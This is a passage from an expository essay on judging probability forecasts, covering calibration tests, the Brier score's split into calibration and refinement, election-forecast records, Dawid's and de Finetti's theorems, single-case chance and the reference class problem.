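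Dawid's forecaster could have failed in this way too. If the likelier outcome had happened every time, the total score would have been 1.97 and z would have been −2.18. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of this was only about 0.6 per cent.

A single forecast can't beat its expected score by much. Under the Brier score, the most it can gain is 0.125, when someone says 0.75 and the event happens, but it can fall short by almost 1. The log score is more lopsided, with a maximum gain of about 0.28 and no limit on the loss. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, use the average difference in log score to measure calibration and see this asymmetry as an advantage. If a system has to judge whether a plane can land safely, they would much rather it were too cautious than too confident.

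One of the systems tested was a language model that classifies Portuguese sentences by whether they are hate speech. The average probability it gave for hate speech was within about 2 percentage points of the actual share. But its log score was on average 0.48 worse than its own probabilities implied, because it was sometimes almost certain and wrong. Among the sentences to which it gave at least a 0.9 probability of being hate speech, the actual share was about 30 percentage points lower than it stated.

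A large z in either direction shows that the forecasts and outcomes don't fit together, but not which of them is odd. *Predicating Predictivity* (2019), an essay by the developer of a system for detecting cheating at chess, uses the test to judge the outcomes rather than the forecasts. The system estimates how likely a human player of a given strength is to choose each move. If we already trust those estimates, a large z is a reason to suspect the player.

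### Errors that cancel

Suppose a forecaster says 0.3 and 0.7 equally often, but the events happen 20 and 60 per cent of the time. Both forecasts are too high by 0.1. The average differences in score are

- for 0.3: (0.2 − 0.3)(1 − 0.6) = −0.04
- for 0.7: (0.6 − 0.7)(1 − 1.4) = +0.04.

They cancel, so z averages zero however many forecasts she makes. In a long record she would fail the test slightly less often than someone whose probabilities were right, about 4.5 per cent of the time instead of 5. The manual for MAPIE, another software package, says of this statistic that "the closer to zero, the better the scores are calibrated", which isn't true here.

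Something similar can happen when a disease becomes rarer after doctors have built a model to predict it. All the stated risks are then too high, but those below one half lower z and those above one half raise it, so the effects can offset each other. This is probably why calzone warns that the test has limited power to detect a change in how common the event is.

Counting the events would reveal this forecaster's errors. If she makes 500 forecasts of each kind, her probabilities imply 500 events, but only about 400 happen. Counting misses other errors, though, as the average results for 1,000 forecasts show.

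| Events given 0.3 happen | Events given 0.7 happen | z from the number of events | z from the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | −6.9 | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | 0 | −6.9 |
| 40% | 60% | 0 | +6.9 |

The count detects forecasts that are too high or too low overall, while the Brier test detects forecasts that are too close to 0 or 1, or too close to 0.5. Together they catch more errors than either does alone, but they still miss some. If a forecaster says 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 equally often and the events happen 15, 40 and 95 per cent of the time respectively, both test statistics average zero.

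*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* describes a case that the Brier test could never detect. A forecaster names medians for many unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. Each median is a value that he thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. But 80 per cent of the true figures turn out to be above his medians. With 100 quantities, that is six standard deviations more than he should have expected. His Brier score is still exactly what he expected, because every forecast was 0.5.

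Forecasts near 0.5 also have little effect on z when a record contains bolder ones. Suppose that events given 0.55 happen 45 per cent of the time. After 100 such forecasts, z averages 2. If we add 100 accurate forecasts of 0.95, the average drops to 0.5, because the bold forecasts add a lot of random variation to the total. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) treats the extra sensitivity near 0 and 1 as a strength, on the grounds that errors there matter most. But which errors matter most depends on how the forecast is used. A patient choosing between two treatments may care a lot about whether a probability is 0.45 or 0.55.

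Other tests avoid some of this cancelling by not reducing the record to one total. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) uses a running sum of the errors x − q, starting with the lowest forecasts. In the example above, 1,000 forecasts each of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would take the sum up to about +50, then down to −50 and back to 0, so the errors show in the path but not in the final total. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test sorts the forecasts into groups and compares the expected and actual numbers of events in each. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately spoiled well-calibrated forecasts, and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test gave stronger evidence of the damage than Spiegelhalter's did.

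### Passing without skill

A forecaster whose probabilities are right in every group may still know very little. *Calibeating* (2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One says 100 per cent before each wet day and 0 before each dry one, and the other always says 50 per cent. Their average Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, exactly the scores their forecasts implied.

The same is true of less extreme forecasts. If it rains on 30 per cent of days, anyone who has looked up that figure can forecast 0.3 every day, expect a score of 0.21 and get about that. A good meteorologist might forecast 0.9 on a quarter of the days and 0.1 on the rest. If it rains at those rates, the meteorologist's expected and actual scores will both be about 0.09. Both forecasters should get a z near zero, but only the meteorologist's forecasts show which days are likely to be wet.

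## What can a long record of forecasts show?

Someone who knows almost nothing can get exactly the score they expect, and errors in opposite directions can cancel in a total. Sorting a record by stated probability helps with both problems. We put all the days given 0.7 in one group, all the days given 0.2 in another, and so on. In each group, we compare the forecast q with f, the share of days on which the event happened. Forecasters are calibrated if f is close to q in every group. Their forecasts are refined if f is close to 0 or 1 in every group, whatever probabilities they stated.

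### Splitting the Brier score

The total Brier score is the sum of a penalty for poor calibration and a penalty for poor refinement. To see why, take one group of n forecasts and write each error as x − q = (x − f) + (f − q). Squaring the errors and adding them up gives

Σ(x − q)² = Σ(x − f)² + n(f − q)² + 2(f − q)Σ(x − f).

The last term is zero, because f is the average outcome in the group and distances from an average cancel. In Σ(x − f)², the nf events that happened contribute (1 − f)² each and the n(1 − f) others contribute f² each, which adds up to nf(1 − f). The group's total is therefore

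n(q − f)² + nf(1 − f),

where n(q − f)² is the calibration part and nf(1 − f) is the refinement part. For the fourteen forecasts that Dawid uses as an example, the parts are as follows.

| Forecast | Times stated | Frequency | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1/3 | 0.003 | 0.667 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1/3 | 0.013 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
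| 0.6 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.090 | 0.750 |
| All | 14 | 1/2 | 0.687 | 2.083 |

The two parts add up to the total score of 2.770. The two forecasts of 0.5 account for 0.5 of the 0.687 in the calibration part, but they added nothing to the test against the forecaster's own expected score.

A calibration part of 0.687 is better than a forecaster should expect even if all their probabilities were right. In a group of n independent events, f has a variance of q(1 − q)/n, so n(q − f)² has an expected value of q(1 − q), however large the group is. These expected values add up to 1.10 for the five groups. The expected total would still be 1.10 with 1,400 forecasts in the same five groups, and that is negligible for a record of that length.

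The split also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. If the forecaster had stated fourteen slightly different probabilities, such as 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31, each group would contain one event. The refinement part would be zero, and the whole score would count as poor calibration. Researchers therefore often pool similar forecasts, which makes the split approximate.

### Calibrated forecasters who know different amounts

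Where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a person who always says 0.3 has a calibration part of zero, and so does a meteorologist whose forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 match how often it rains after each. Their average scores, 0.21 and 0.09 respectively, come entirely from refinement.

Listeners can repair poor calibration more easily than poor refinement. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.1 before every wet day and 0.9 before every dry one, anyone who has seen the record can replace 0.1 with 1 and 0.9 with 0 and get perfect forecasts. Replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency in its group removes the calibration part of the score and leaves the refinement part unchanged. But this relabelling cannot separate wet days from dry ones if the forecaster says 0.3 every day. It also needs a long record. After Dawid's fourteen forecasts, it would change 0.5 to certainty on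 the basis of two events.

Sometimes one calibrated forecaster is better than another for every purpose. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Erin says 0.9 on half the days and 0.1 on the rest, Finn says 0.7 and 0.3 equally often, and both are calibrated. Anyone who hears Erin's forecasts can produce forecasts as good as Finn's by adding noise. When she says 0.9, they say 0.7 with probability 0.75 and 0.3 otherwise. When she says 0.1, they say 0.3 with probability 0.75 and 0.7 otherwise. It then rains on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 per cent of the days to which they give 0.7. Adding noise can't make forecasts more useful, so Erin's are at least as useful as Finn's for any decision.

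The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg developed this kind of comparison in the early 1980s. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends it to events with several possible outcomes, and argues that people have reasons independent of scores to want both calibration and the ability to sort events.

### Calibration under other scoring rules

The split works for every proper scoring rule. The calibration part measures how much worse the stated probabilities scored than the group frequencies would have. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, explain what this means for someone making a decision. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.3 chance of rain on a group of days, and it rains on only 20 per cent of them. Höltgen's umbrella carrier, whose threshold is 0.25, takes the umbrella every time and loses an average of 0.8 units a day. Leaving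 it at home would have meant losing 0.6. The difference of 0.2, which economists call regret, is the calibration part under the scoring rule based on that decision. If the forecasts are calibrated, nobody could have done better by always responding differently to "30 per cent".

Foster and Hart prove that if the calibration part of a forecaster's Brier score shrinks to zero, so does the calibration part under every other proper rule with bounded penalties. Under such a rule, the extra penalty for stating q when the frequency is f is at most a constant times the distance between q and f. The Brier calibration part is the average squared distance, and an average distance is never larger than the square root of the average squared distance. So the calibration part under the other rule is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier one.

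Because of the square root, the regret can be much larger than the Brier calibration part. If the forecaster says 0.26 and it rains on 24 per cent of those days, the calibration part is only 0.0004 a day, but the umbrella carrier's regret is 0.04. Both go to zero as the forecasts improve. The log score is excluded because it is unbounded. A forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to events that happen once in 10,000 times has a Brier calibration part of 0.00000001 per forecast but an infinite log score.

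Refinement doesn't carry over in this way. Suppose Gwen forecasts for the same place as Erin and is also perfectly calibrated. She says 1 on a quarter of the days, 0 on another quarter and 0.5 on the rest. Her average Brier score is 0.125, which is worse than Erin's 0.09. But someone who acts only when rain is at least 95 per cent likely can use Gwen's forecasts and not Erin's. A scoring rule that puts enough weight on such thresholds will rank Gwen first. Foster and Hart give a similar example with ten forecasts, in which the Brier score and the spherical score disagree about the refinement of two perfectly calibrated forecasters. So people who use different bounded rules can agree that a long record is calibrated but disagree about which calibrated forecaster is best.

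### Rain in Chicago

Weather forecasters have some of the longest records. The US National Weather Service has routinely given probabilities of rain since 1965, and Dawid's slides include an encyclopedia page with a graph of 2,820 forecasts for 12-hour periods in Chicago between 1972 and 1976. According to the page, a single forecaster made them, although according to the slide's caption they came from all the Weather Service's forecasters there. The graph compares each stated probability with how often it rained when that probability was given. The agreement is excellent, according to the encyclopedia, and typical of experienced forecasters.

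Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, also concluded that American weather forecasters could state probabilities reliably. Their evidence included forecasts of the day's highest and lowest temperatures. A forecaster might give a 75 per cent chance that Denver's highest temperature will be between 63 and 67 °F. Such ranges are calibrated if 75 per cent of them contain the actual temperature.

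These results are good evidence that people can attach sensible numbers to their uncertainty, at least when they forecast the same kind of event every day and soon find out what happened. But dividing even 2,820 forecasts into groups leaves fairly small samples. If 200 of them were forecasts of 0.7, for example, the frequency of rain on those days would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, assuming the days were independent. A forecaster could therefore easily appear well calibrated even if the long-run frequency of rain after a forecast of 0.7 were 0.66.

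### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose that events given 0.7 actually happen 60 per cent of the time. By the forecaster's own figures, the frequency in n independent cases has a standard error of √(0.21/n). The gap of 0.1 therefore averages two standard errors when

n = 4 × 0.21/0.1² = 84.

With 84 cases we still have only about an even chance of catching the mistake, and we need about 230 for a 90 per cent chance. Smaller mistakes take many more cases to find. The gap averages two standard errors after 336 cases if the events happen 65 per cent of the time, and after 8,400 cases if they happen 69 per cent of the time.

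These counts include only forecasts of exactly 0.7. Someone who uses the eleven probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 equally often needs more than 900 forecasts to make 84 at 0.7. Weather forecasters can do that in a few years, but American presidential elections happen once every four years, so 84 elections take 336 years.

### Forecasts of presidential elections

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take before a better election forecaster had at least a 95 per cent chance of having a better record than a worse one. They assumed that elections are independent and that the forecasters' skill never changes. Both assumptions make forecasters easier to tell apart than they really are.

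| Better forecaster | Rival | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the winner 95% of the time | Tosses a coin | 6 | 24 |
| Names the winner 75% of the time | Tosses a coin | 24 | 96 |
| Names the winner 55% of the time | Tosses a coin | 559 | 2,236 |
| Correctly says 0.89 | Says 0.5 | 7 | 28 |
| Correctly says 0.89 | Says 0.75 | 51 | 204 |
| Correctly says 0.89 | Says 0.85 | 647 | 2,588 |

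The 75 per cent in the table is the record of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, which had correctly predicted three of the previous four winners. The 0.89 is the probability it gave Joe Biden just before the 2020 election.

The last three rows compare Brier scores. A forecast of 0.89 gets a better average score than 0.85 whenever the event happens more than 87 per cent of the time, the midpoint between them. If the true rate is 89 per cent, the observed frequency can easily stay below 87 per cent for centuries by chance. The paper's claim that the plain distance |x − q| gives identical results must be a mistake. Under that rule, 0.89 beats 0.85 whenever the event happens more than half the time, and a forecast of 1 beats both.

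It might seem that the results in fifty states would provide fifty times as much evidence. But when the polls are wrong in one state, they are often wrong in the same direction in others. Suppose that a forecaster's successes in any two states in the same election have a correlation of ρ. For N states and T elections, Grimmer and colleagues show that the measured accuracy has a variance of

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T,

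where σ² is the variance for a single state. Adding more states reduces only the first term. With a correlation of 0.2, fifty states provide as much evidence as about 4.6 independent ones, and dividing them into thousands of counties could never raise this above 5.

The researchers also simulated thousands of years of elections, treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth. Using state-level Brier scores, they needed 21 elections, or 84 years, to distinguish the true model from *The Economist*'s forecast. They needed 56 years to rule out even FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 forecast.

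The statistician Andrew Gelman, who works on *The Economist*'s forecasts, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that this overstates the problem. A landslide and a narrow win both count as x = 1, but forecasters also predict the margin, and their models correctly made one side a strong favourite in elections such as those of 1984 and 1996. He thinks the margins already show that good forecasts beat a coin toss. Grimmer and his colleagues answered that it would still take 48 years to show that a forecaster who names the winner 85 per cent of the time beats a coin toss. Their calculation counts only wins and losses, so it doesn't answer Gelman's point about margins.

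But Gelman agrees with them that reasonable forecasts are harder to compare. He says it is "pretty much impossible to choose between them on empirical grounds", although outcomes can discredit a model that gave Hillary Clinton a 99 per cent chance of winning in 2016. Margins can show that a model predicts votes well, but turning a predicted margin into a probability of winning requires knowing how often large errors occur, and there have been few elections to learn that from.

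### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Whether a forecaster is calibrated depends on the outcomes, but Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run.

The theorem covers more than groups of equal forecasts. A critic may test the forecaster on any selection of days, as long as the critic decides whether to include each day before its outcome is known. Otherwise, the critic could make any forecaster look bad by selecting only dry days. Dawid gives the example of prime-numbered weekdays that follow two wet and two dry days and have a forecast above 0.6. If the selection never runs out of days, the forecaster must believe with probability 1 that the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days will converge.

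As in the sequential version of Spiegelhalter's test, the variances of the errors x − q add up by the forecaster's own figures, and none is larger than 1/4. Divide the error on the first selected day by 1, on the second by 2, on the third by 3 and so on, and add up the results. However many days there are, the variance of the sum is at most

¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41.

By a theorem about such sums, the sum converges to a finite value with probability 1. Whenever it converges, the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

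Dawid found this result troubling because real forecasters are often badly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster thinks the order of wet and dry days is irrelevant and initially considers every long-run frequency of rain equally likely. After r wet days out of n, his probability of rain on the next day is (r + 1)/(n + 2). Now suppose half of all days are wet, but 80 per cent of the days after a wet day are also wet. His forecasts settle near 0.5, so he is calibrated overall but badly calibrated on the days after a wet day. His own probabilities implied that such a long-run failure had zero chance of happening.

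The forecaster can't coherently start saying 0.8 after a wet day, though that is the natural remedy, because his forecast of 0.5 already took account of every earlier outcome, including the evidence of his own failure. This conflicts with what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that one shouldn't give zero probability to something that could happen. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would a computer model, and change or replace them if they do badly. He admitted that nothing guarantees the replacement will do better.

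The statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not this conclusion. In a comment published with *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, he pointed out that the forecaster in the theorem has decided in advance how to respond to every possible observation and scientific discovery, which no human being could do. Such a forecaster would already have decided what to do about a bad record. Kadane asked, "So why should I change anything now?" He also noted that no finite record can settle what will happen in the limit.

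Kadane explains in his comment why the theorem needn't worry real people very much. They haven't thought of everything, so a bad record can alert them to something they overlooked. De Finetti allowed for this when he distinguished revising a careless opinion from updating it on new information. This is also a reason to check one's record, which is largely what Dawid wanted forecasters to do.

### Seidenfeld's objections

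In "Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules" (1985), Teddy Seidenfeld argued, partly on the basis of Dawid's theorem, that calibration is a poor standard for judging forecasts. If all coherent forecasters are certain that they will be calibrated in the long run, then two who disagree both expect to meet the standard. Calibration therefore gives neither a reason to prefer the other's opinion, and Seidenfeld called it "otiose", or pointless.

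He thought that calibration does harm in the short run because it rewards hedging. Suppose that a forecaster believes in rain to degree 0.9 on Monday and 0.1 on Tuesday, and that the days are independent. If she states these probabilities, each forecast forms its own group, and she expects a calibration part of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If she says 0.5 for both days, they form one group, and she expects a calibration part of only 0.09. This halves her expected penalty but hides her belief that rain is much more likely on Monday than on Tuesday.

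The usual reply is to score calibration and refinement together. By saying 0.5 twice, the forecaster in Seidenfeld's example raises her expected refinement score from 0 to 0.41 and her expected Brier score from 0.18 to 0.50. The total score is strictly proper, even though the calibration part alone isn't. The example is therefore a good reason not to reward people for calibration alone, but we can still use calibration to find faults in forecasts that people made for other reasons.

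Seidenfeld also objected to using surveys of many questions to correct people's probabilities. He argued that such a survey is useless unless we consider how the questions are connected. If someone overestimates the populations of ten cities because of one mistaken belief about the country, the ten errors should count more like one error than ten. Daily forecasts with feedback partly avoid this problem, because the forecaster can learn from each error before making the next forecast.

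The objection about the long run is harder to answer. *The calibration question* suggests that subjectivists may well attribute a bad record to luck, but have to balance this against a sense that their knowledge was inadequate. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the balance to the forecaster's judgement.

A stronger reply is that two forecasters who keep disagreeing can't both pass the test, even if both expect to. Suppose one forecast keeps exceeding the other by more than 0.1. A critic can select those days in advance. On them, the two average forecasts differ by more than 0.1, so the frequency of rain can't match both. Dawid states the result more generally: if two sequences of forecasts that a computer could calculate both pass the test on every selection a computer could make in advance, the difference between them must shrink to zero.

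So outcomes can distinguish between coherent forecasters, but only in an infinitely long record. Dawid adds that there may be no way to compute forecasts that pass every such test, and that which forecasts pass depends on the information the forecasters use. Two forecasters who see only past rainfall must end up agreeing if both pass, but someone who also knows the temperature may pass with different probabilities for the same days.

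## Is there a true probability for the single case?

Suppose rain tomorrow has a true probability c that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A forecast of q would then be right if q equalled c, even if the day turned out dry. Its expected Brier score would be c(1 − c) + (c − q)², and the second term would measure how wrong the forecast was. De Finetti denied that any such c exists. People who disagree with him usually take c to be a physical chance or a frequency.

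### Physical chance

The best examples come from physics. An atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has a chance of about 5.5 per cent of decaying within a year. The American philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, holds that the atom has this chance whatever anyone believes, and whether or not other atoms like it exist. Someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance of decaying that year seems to be wrong about the atom. De Finetti's comparison with a taste for castor oil is much less convincing here than it was for the numerologist.

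Karl Popper argued that single-case chances are propensities. Dawid compares them to the tendency of a lump of arsenic to kill anyone who eats it, which is there even if nobody ever eats it. Lewis points out that a fair coin has some chance of producing any frequency of heads, so the chance and the frequency can differ.

Lewis was a subjectivist, but he thought that people need both degrees of belief and chances. He connected the two with a short questionnaire. If a woman is sure that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads at noon, she should believe to degree 0.5 that it will. If she then learns that it landed heads in 86 of its previous 100 tosses but is still sure of the chance, her belief should stay at 0.5, because the earlier tosses matter only as evidence about the chance. But if a reliable witness tells her in the afternoon that the coin landed heads, her belief should rise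 to nearly 1.

Lewis called the general rule the Principal Principle. If a reasonable person knows that an event has a chance of c, and has no information that bears on the event in any other way, she believes in it to degree c. If she is unsure of the chance, she averages the possibilities. In Lewis's example she gives a probability of 27 per cent to a chance of 0.5, 22 per cent to a chance of 0.35 and 51 per cent to a chance of 0.8. Her belief in heads should then be

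0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.62.

Chances also change with time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42 per cent at the start, 26 per cent at 11:30 after some bad turns, and 78 per cent at 11:45. A forecast of 42 per cent made at 11:00 would be right, whatever happened later.

The principle covers how to use a known chance, but, as Dawid notes, it doesn't help anyone find one. Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, points out that quantum mechanics and statistical mechanics both use chances, but physicists and philosophers don't agree on what chances are. Höltgen adds that some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic and fit the same experiments. Even if quantum chances are real, nobody could calculate one for an ordinary coin toss.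 In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device, which they used in casinos, that predicted roulette results better than the standard odds, even though those odds look like physical facts about the wheel.

Propensities also fit awkwardly with conditional probabilities. A disease may have a tendency to produce a positive test, but a positive test today has no tendency to have produced the disease last year. Yet the rules of probability give both the probability of the test result given the disease and the probability of the disease given the test result. *The propensity theory* (2007) names two problems for the view, this one and how to decide which cases count as the same set-up, and tries to solve both with a theory of causation.

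Physics can give a probability of decay for a single tritium atom because it treats all tritium atoms as alike. Physicists can count decays in a large sample and apply the result to one atom. No theory treats two evenings, or two women, as alike in this way.

### Which women are like Angelina Jolie?

When Jolie reported her 87 per cent risk of breast cancer, she added that the risk is different for each woman. Dawid traces the number to the website of Myriad Genetics, which gave people with a mutation in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene a risk of "up to 87%" by the age of 70. So the figure describes a group, and "up to" implies that the risk was lower for some people with these mutations.

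The following figures are invented, but they show how the answer depends on the group.

| Class | Women in the records | Cancer by 70 | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 100,000 | 8,000 | 8% |
| Women with the mutation | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| … whose mothers had the disease | 300 | 261 | 87% |
| … who exercise every day | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| … with both characteristics | 4 | 3 | 75% |

A woman with the mutation who exercises every day and whose mother had breast cancer belongs to all five classes. The last class describes her best, but it contains only four women, so its frequency has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the reference class problem.

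As we add details about the woman, the class shrinks until only she is left, and then the frequency is 0 or 1. If the frequency settled down along the way, we could call that stable value her true risk. Dawid calls this "deep" risk, and sees little evidence that it exists.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a standard example about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 spectators, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 former Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The probability that he didn't pay seems to be 99 per cent if we class him as a spectator, 10 per cent if we class him as a former Scout, and 33 per cent if we class him as a Canadian.

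These numbers show that Alfred paid. If nine Scouts and two Canadians paid but only 10 people paid in total, one of the payers must have been both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. Someone who picked a single class would have missed this. Real data rarely determine the answer this way, but the example is a good reason to use all the information instead of looking for the one correct class.

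Even if the 87 per cent is a degree of belief, a doctor still has to decide which facts should guide it, as *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues.

Some researchers have tried to express the difficulty of single-case probability as a margin of error around one person's risk. In a paper on predicting violence, Stephen Hart and two colleagues consider a card player who wins 75 per cent of the time, and give this probability a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 99 per cent for a single deal. Dawid rejects the calculation because the player will either win or lose the deal, and an interval is no use for describing that.

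### Exchangeability

De Finetti could explain why doctors should consider frequencies without assuming that Jolie had a true risk. His explanation starts from beliefs in which order doesn't matter.

Suppose a woman is about to watch someone toss a drawing pin many times. Her beliefs are exchangeable if she gives the same probability to any two equally long sequences with the same number of "point up" results. For example, she must consider up-up-down, up-down-up and down-up-up equally likely. She doesn't have to regard the tosses as independent. If she did, seeing the first hundred results wouldn't change her probability for the next one.

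She doesn't have to think the cases are identical either. In Dawid's example, someone who knows that some students are brighter than others, but not which ones, can reasonably treat the students' exam results as exchangeable.

De Finetti's representation theorem describes what exchangeable beliefs must look like. We can get to it in four steps.

1. Suppose there will be N tosses, and K of them will land point up. The woman doesn't know K, but she has a probability for each possible value.
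2. For a given K, she considers every order equally likely. Her beliefs are therefore the same as if someone were drawing balls from an urn of N balls, K of them white, without putting any back.
3. Now consider only the first n tosses, where n is much smaller than N. Taking a few balls from a huge urn hardly changes its contents, so each draw is white with a probability of about θ = K/N, whatever the other draws were. A particular sequence with r ups has a probability of about θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ.
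4. Since she doesn't know θ, she averages this over all its possible values, using the weights she gives them.

If the series could go on for ever, the approximation becomes exact:

P(sequence) = ∫ θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ dF(θ),

where F contains her weights for θ. (The condition about going on for ever matters. If an urn holds one white and one black ball, the two draws are exchangeable, but they can't both be white. No mixture of this kind gives that result while leaving white and black equally likely.)

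In this formula, θ is the share of ups in a very long series, and F describes the woman's opinion about that share. The formula looks like a statistician's model of a pin with an unknown true probability θ, but none of the steps used a true probability for any toss.

### Learning from seven successes in ten

The theorem also explains how she learns. Suppose that she initially considers every value of θ equally likely, and then sees 7 ups in 10 tosses. Her initial probability for that exact sequence was

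∫ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = 7! × 3!/11! = 1/1320.

Her probability for the same sequence followed by another up was

∫ θ⁸(1 − θ)³ dθ = 8! × 3!/12! = 1/1980.

By the product rule, her probability for an up on the next toss is the second number divided by the first, 1320/1980 = 8/12, or about 0.67. She started at 0.5 and has moved most of the way to the observed frequency of 0.7.

Dawid describes an urn that gives exactly the same probabilities. It starts with one red ball and one green ball. After each draw, someone puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour. After 7 red draws and 3 green ones, the urn holds 8 red and 4 green balls, so the next ball is red with probability 8/12. The share of red draws will settle down in the long run, but the early draws help determine where, so there was no fixed long-run share to discover at the start.

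People who start with different weights for θ come to agree if they see enough tosses. Suppose a man starts with the weights the woman would have after 9 ups and 9 downs, which are concentrated around one half. After 7 ups in 10 tosses, he gives the next up a probability of 17/30, or 0.57, compared with her 0.67. After 700 ups in 1,000 tosses, both give it a probability of about 0.70. But someone who starts out certain that θ is 0.5 will keep giving 0.5, however many tosses they see.

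So two people who judge the tosses exchangeable, and keep an open mind about θ, have good reason to follow the same frequencies. If they learned θ, both would adopt it as their degree of belief, just as people should adopt a known chance under the Principal Principle. In *Chance and Necessity*, Spohn goes further and reinterprets de Finetti's position as a theory of chance, in which people project chances onto the world.

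Exchangeability is itself a judgement, though, and new information can undo it. Jolie's doctors could treat her as exchangeable with other women with the mutation only while they knew nothing relevant that set her apart. More than one exchangeability judgement can also apply to the same case. Suppose a student, Karl, fails 10 per cent of his exams, but 40 per cent of students fail statistics. Dawid notes that if both the students and the exams are exchangeable, someone could base their belief that Karl will fail statistics on either frequency. Using all the results together would be better, but the mathematics is difficult. De Finetti's theorem therefore explains why frequencies matter but does not solve the reference class problem.

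### Agreement in the limit

Even if there is no true probability, forecasting programs that pass every computable test of calibration on the same sequence of outcomes must end up agreeing. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, concluded that one can regard the agreed values as the correct, objective forecasts for that sequence. The result doesn't need repeated trials of the same event, so the sequence could include rain one day and an election the next.

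This is the most serious challenge to de Finetti's denial that a single case has a true probability, but it doesn't establish one for any particular day. A forecaster can change the forecasts for any finite number of days, such as tomorrow's from 0.7 to 0.1, and remain calibrated in the limit.

The correct values also depend on the information used. If one forecaster passes using only past rainfall and another passes using temperature too, their forecasts can differ on a given day, but the second's will average 0.4 in the long run on the days when the first says 0.4. Someone who knew everything might be able to say 0 or 1 every day, but 0.4 would still be right for someone who knew only the past rainfall, even in a deterministic world.

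No program is guaranteed to find the agreed values. For any program that forecasts from past weather, there is a possible climate in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. A critic can select either the days with forecasts below 0.5, when it always rains, or the other days, when it never rains. At least one of these selections is infinite, and the program fails on it. A second program could predict this climate perfectly by running the first and forecasting rain exactly when the first program's forecast is below 0.5, but it would fail in a climate constructed against it in the same way. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved a result of this kind about coherent forecasters.

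Dawid doesn't treat the limit as evidence of hidden true risks. In a footnote to *On Individual Risk*, he says he shouldn't be judged on how well he estimates objective individual risks, partly because "there are no such things!"

### Settling a disagreement with data

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that if two models often assign substantially different probabilities to the same person, a finite amount of data can show that at least one is wrong and can be used to improve it.

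Suppose models A and B each estimate the probability that each of 10,000 patients will return to hospital. Their estimates differ by at least 0.15 for 2,000 patients, and A's is higher for 1,200 of those. For these 1,200 patients, A's estimates average 0.50 and B's average 0.30. If 35 per cent of these patients return, A's average is too high by 0.15 and B's is too low by 0.05.

We can then lower A's forecast for each of the 1,200 by 0.15. This brings the average error in the group to zero and lowers A's average Brier score for the group by 0.15², or 0.0225. Then we find another large group on which the models disagree and repeat the process. Every round improves a model's score by at least some minimum amount, and Brier scores can't go below zero, so the process must end. It ends only when the models' forecasts are close for almost everyone.

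The groups must be large enough that luck doesn't explain the difference, but the amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. Roth and Tolbert conclude that the reference class problem becomes less serious when people make many predictions, although it remains for any one person.

Both parties must also accept the data as a fair sample of the people they are forecasting for. That assumption is close to exchangeability, and de Finetti would have called it a judgement. Someone who expects future patients to differ from those in the data can coherently reject the correction.

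Even when models agree, their shared forecast may also not be the true probability. Roth and colleagues compare two worlds. In one, every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain. In the other, God chose the wet days at random before time began, so each day's probability is 0 or 1. No weather record could distinguish the two. If a forecaster in the second world somehow did better than a constant forecast of 50 per cent, the data would show that the others should change their forecasts. Without such a forecaster, they might all agree on 50 per cent for ever.

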